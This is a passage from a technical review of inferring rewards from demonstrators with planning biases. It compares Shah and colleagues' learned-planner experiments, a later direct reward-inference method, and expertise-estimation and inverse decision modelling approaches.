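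The second algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses this network to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. No penalty keeps the network close to the optimal planner during this second step.

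### Results for twelve simulated demonstrators

The tests used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a positive or negative reward. Each of the 8,000 demonstrations was a complete policy covering every square rather than one path through the grid. The first algorithm used 7,000 of them to train the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The second inferred the rewards for all 8,000 and used another 7,000 simulated optimal policies to set its starting point. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

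The six kinds of demonstrator were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner with a short time horizon, and one planner that was overconfident and one that was underconfident about where its moves would take it. Each kind had one version without noise and one with Boltzmann noise.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and then kept it fixed. This shows what learning the planner adds. They also inferred rewards with an exact calculation instead of the network, using slightly smoothed value iteration and assuming an unbiased demonstrator.

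The table gives the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the highest possible return. The second and third rows are averages of the paper's figures for the individual demonstrators.

| Demonstrators | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner and reward learned together | Exact planner, assumed unbiased |
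|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Six without noise | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Six with noise | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 |
| Optimal, no noise | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Myopic, no noise | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Myopic, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about the second algorithm. It defines the algorithm as training the planner and the reward together, but the 86.2 percent that its text reports for optimal demonstrators comes from "Coord w/ init", the column for a variant that trains them in turn. The joint version reached 88.5 percent, and the figures above for the second algorithm come from its column, "Joint w/ init". The known-rewards figures come from "Algorithm 1", and those for the exact planner from "VI".

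The two learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption, but mostly because each fixed assumption failed on about half of the demonstrators. A learner that knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann planning for the noisy ones and optimal planning for the rest, would have averaged 85.7 percent. Joint training improved on that average by less than one percentage point, and learning the planner from known rewards improved on it by about four.

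Almost all of that four-point gain came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learner reached 98.5 percent for the naive one, compared with 77.3 percent under the Boltzmann assumption, and 98.8 percent for the sophisticated one, compared with 74.5 percent. For the other ten demonstrators, the average gain over the better-matched assumption was less than 0.1 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can learn how noisy a demonstrator is, but weaker evidence that it can learn systematic planning errors.

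### Myopic demonstrators

For the myopic demonstrator without noise, learning the planner did not help. The two learned planners reached 81.0 and 82.6 percent, while a network that assumed an optimal demonstrator reached 82.8 percent. The exact planner did best, at 87.5 percent, although it did not account for the myopia either.

One reason may be the difficulty of representing a sharp cut-off. Another may be that the network used only ten rounds of value iteration. If each round passes values only to neighbouring squares, as in Tamar and colleagues' grid experiments, a reward more than ten steps away may have no influence on the predicted action. Tamar and colleagues used more rounds for larger grids to avoid this. Shah and colleagues added a convolution before the planning rounds, which made the network better at imitating an optimal planner and may have spread the rewards somewhat further.

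Learning the planner did help when the demonstrator was noisy. The network trained on known rewards reached 95.6 percent for the noisy myopic demonstrator, compared with 90.8 percent under the Boltzmann assumption. Noisy choices show how much better one action is than another, and the learner here received the exact probabilities of those choices. A learner that saw only a few walks would have much less information.

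The experiment also made it easier for a learner that ignores myopia to do well. A complete policy shows what the demonstrator would do from squares next to a distant reward, which a single walk might never reach. To earn a high return, the learner mainly has to find the best square, because an agent can go there and stay. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why assuming optimality worked well for several noiseless demonstrators. A large error in the value of another square might hardly affect the score.

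### The cost of approximate planning

When demonstrators were optimal and noise-free, the exact planner reached 98.1 percent and the two learned planners reached 86.9 and 88.5 percent. Every planner either assumed the right behaviour or could learn it, so most of the roughly ten-point gap probably comes from approximating planning with a network. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases.

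The exact planner beat both learned planners on all six demonstrators without noise, even though five of those demonstrators had a bias that it ignored. With noise, the exact planner often failed badly. It reached only 8.7 percent for the ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator, and its average of 71.9 percent over all twelve demonstrators was well below that of either learned planner. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact Boltzmann planner, or exact planners with the correct biases. Chan and colleagues later made that kind of comparison with exact models and found that the right model greatly reduced the error.

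### Accurate predictions with a useless reward

Joint training worked only if it started from an optimal planner. Without that starting point, the rewards it inferred earned 2.6 percent of the possible return, and training the planner and the reward in turn gave −3.9 percent. Joint training's 2.6 percent was the same for all twelve demonstrators, so the method seems to have learned nothing useful about what any of them wanted.

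Yet this method was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and tested how often each method predicted the demonstrator's action. The results for optimal demonstrators were almost the reverse of the results for reward:

| Method | Actions predicted (%) | Possible return earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4 | 2.6 |
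| Joint training from the optimal start | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Exact planner | 25.7 | 98.1 |

No method could reach perfect accuracy, because several actions are often equally good. But choosing the most accurate of these methods would have meant choosing the one with the useless reward. This probably happened because the network and the reward adapted to each other. If the network learns to plan towards large negative numbers, for example, it can predict behaviour well from a reward that would send any ordinary planner to the wrong place. Starting from an optimal planner gives the numbers their usual meaning before training begins.

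### Learning the reward directly

Among the studies here, only *Supervised Reward Inference*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, repeated the 2019 comparison, with a clearly better result. It reran the grid experiment with mostly the original code and 30 runs instead of ten, and added a method that doesn't learn a planner. This method trains a neural network on 5,000 policies with known rewards. The network then takes a demonstrator's policy and directly outputs a reward for every square.

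This direct method came close to the maximum return for every kind of demonstrator, including the myopic ones, and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in every condition. The behaviour therefore contained enough information to earn nearly all of the possible return, and much of the loss in 2019 came from the method used then. *Supervised Reward Inference* suggests that the older method lost accuracy because it had to approximate the demonstrator with a planning network, then solve a second problem to work backwards through that network.

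The direct method can also use what it has learned about typical rewards. The paper proves that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards weighted by their probability given the behaviour. The return of any fixed policy is proportional to the rewards, so planning with this average gives the highest expected return.

Suppose that in the training data, people with a four-step view take the snack when the meal is six steps away, and that the meal is worth 10 in half of these cases and 1 in the other half. For a new person who takes the snack, the direct method estimates the meal's value at 5.5. A helper would then go to the meal, because its expected discounted value is 2.9 and the snack's is 0.81. This is the right decision on average. But the estimate comes entirely from other people in the training data, since this person's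 choice gives no information about the meal. If the new person belongs to a group with different tastes, the estimate may be badly wrong.

In a further test, simulated robot arms moved towards goals in ways that few planning models would allow for. In one condition, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. In another, it reached towards where it should put an object, without picking the object up. The method inferred rewards from these gestures, and a new robot trained with them scored 0.82, where 1 means being at the goal throughout and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. A robot trained with the true rewards scored 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored no more than zero.

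These results required a lot of data. For the circling behaviour, the method scored 0.78 on picking up and placing an object when it had 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, it scored 0.02. Reaching a goal was easier, with scores of 0.93 and 0.50 for the same amounts of data. In some cases the robot also found and exploited states that the labels had not covered, where the inferred reward was wrongly high.

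All the demonstrators in the original grid experiment and the rerun were simulated, and the direct method requires new demonstrators to behave like those in the training data. Collecting thousands of examples of human behaviour with known rewards would be expensive. The direct method can also help someone reach the meal without identifying what they did wrong, such as stopping planning too soon.

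Planning networks have since improved. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute the weakness of earlier value iteration networks to too few planning rounds and too simple an internal model of the environment. Their version has up to 5,000 layers and can solve 100 by 100 mazes that take thousands of steps. Using it could remove much of the approximation error in the 2019 experiment, but the paper does not address inferring rewards from people who plan badly.

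A language model trained on human behaviour might also serve as the learned planner, but none of these studies tried one. Neither Zandonati and colleagues nor Horter and colleagues trained their language models to plan as a particular demonstrator would.

### Comparing demonstrators with different skills

If several people do the same task, a learner may be able to identify errors without known rewards, by looking at where the people differ. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person $i$ a skill level $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each state, and assume that the person's policy is

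$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|},$$

where $\pi^*$ is a good policy that all of them share and $|A|$ is the number of actions. A fully skilled person follows $\pi^*$, and a person with no skill acts at random. The method learns the shared policy and the skill levels together, using only the actions and the identity of the person who took each one.

The method did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. In one set of tests, the data came from six people of varying skill who had steered a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. The method scored 66.4 on average over seven selections of this data, compared with 61.6 for the strongest imitation method that ignored skill. When both methods had all the data, they tied at 78.0. For chess endgames, the method divided the players into five groups by rating and estimated average skills that were in the right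 order but differed only slightly, from 0.921 in the weakest group to 0.933 in the strongest.

The method learns a policy rather than a reward, and it treats every lack of skill as randomness. Suppose nine commuters always take route A because they haven't discovered that route B is better, and a tenth always takes B. The model can treat the nine as experts and the tenth as choosing at random, or it can treat the tenth as the expert and the nine as choosing at random. The first explanation makes each day's choices 256 times as probable as the second, so the model infers that A is the better route.

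Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the approach to rewards. They assume that each person pursues a personal version of a shared reward $R$ and makes Boltzmann choices:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta_i\,Q_{R+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the person's error about the reward, $\beta_i$ measures how consistently they choose, and $Q_{R+\varepsilon_i}$ is the "soft" action value under their version of the reward. In simulations on a small grid, with five demonstrators at a time and 121 combinations of error and noise, policies learned this way earned 30.3 percent more on average than those from standard IRL. In one example, the demonstrators went too often to one of three rewarded corners. Standard IRL overrated that corner, but the new method removed the bias.

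Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only in that grid, and they don't guarantee that their method infers a better reward than standard IRL. The data alone can't determine how much of a person's apparent reward is shared and how much is error. In the extreme case, the shared reward could be zero, with a separate $\varepsilon_i$ explaining everything each person does. For larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this with a penalty that keeps the individual errors small.

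The simulated errors also suited the method because they were independent and centred on zero. Such errors tend to cancel out across people, but a shared planning limit does not. If five people on the snack-and-meal line all look four steps ahead, they all take the snack from the original start. A shared reward in which the meal is worth little explains this without individual errors, so the penalty favours that explanation. Comparing the five could help if some looked further ahead than others. Even then, a fixed error in someone's reward poorly describes a short-sighted person, who ignores the meal from six steps away but prefers it from four.

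### Choosing which limits to learn

Shah and colleagues suggest that learners need a middle ground between networks that can represent almost any planner and models that assume one specific bias. Jarrett and colleagues developed a general framework of this kind, inverse decision modelling. An analyst chooses a planner with a few meaningful parameters, fixes some and infers the rest from behaviour. For example, an analyst studying doctors might fix the value of a correct diagnosis and the cost of a test, then infer how readily each doctor changes course.

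Inference in this framework finds the values of the free parameters that best represent the observed behaviour. If no values reproduce the behaviour exactly, the result is an approximation within the chosen family of planners. Jarrett and colleagues criticise value iteration networks because the learned weights have no clear meaning and so don't show what kind of bias a person has.

In Jarrett and colleagues' main example, a person maximises expected reward minus three costs of processing information, which arise in choosing actions, adopting a view of how the world works and updating beliefs. Each is much like the single cost in Ortega and Braun's model. The costs are meant to describe traits such as how flexibly someone makes decisions, how optimistic their beliefs are and how well they tolerate surprise. Unlike the grid experiments, the model also allows for people who see only part of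 their situation and interpret it in a biased way.

Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches differently, using neural networks for the policies but choosing in advance which planning depths those policies represent. Jarrett and colleagues' example has a discount factor but no planning depth. An analyst who used it to study someone who plans only four steps ahead would have to add that limit to the model. Otherwise, the inference might attribute the person's short-sightedness to inflexible decisions or pessimistic beliefs.
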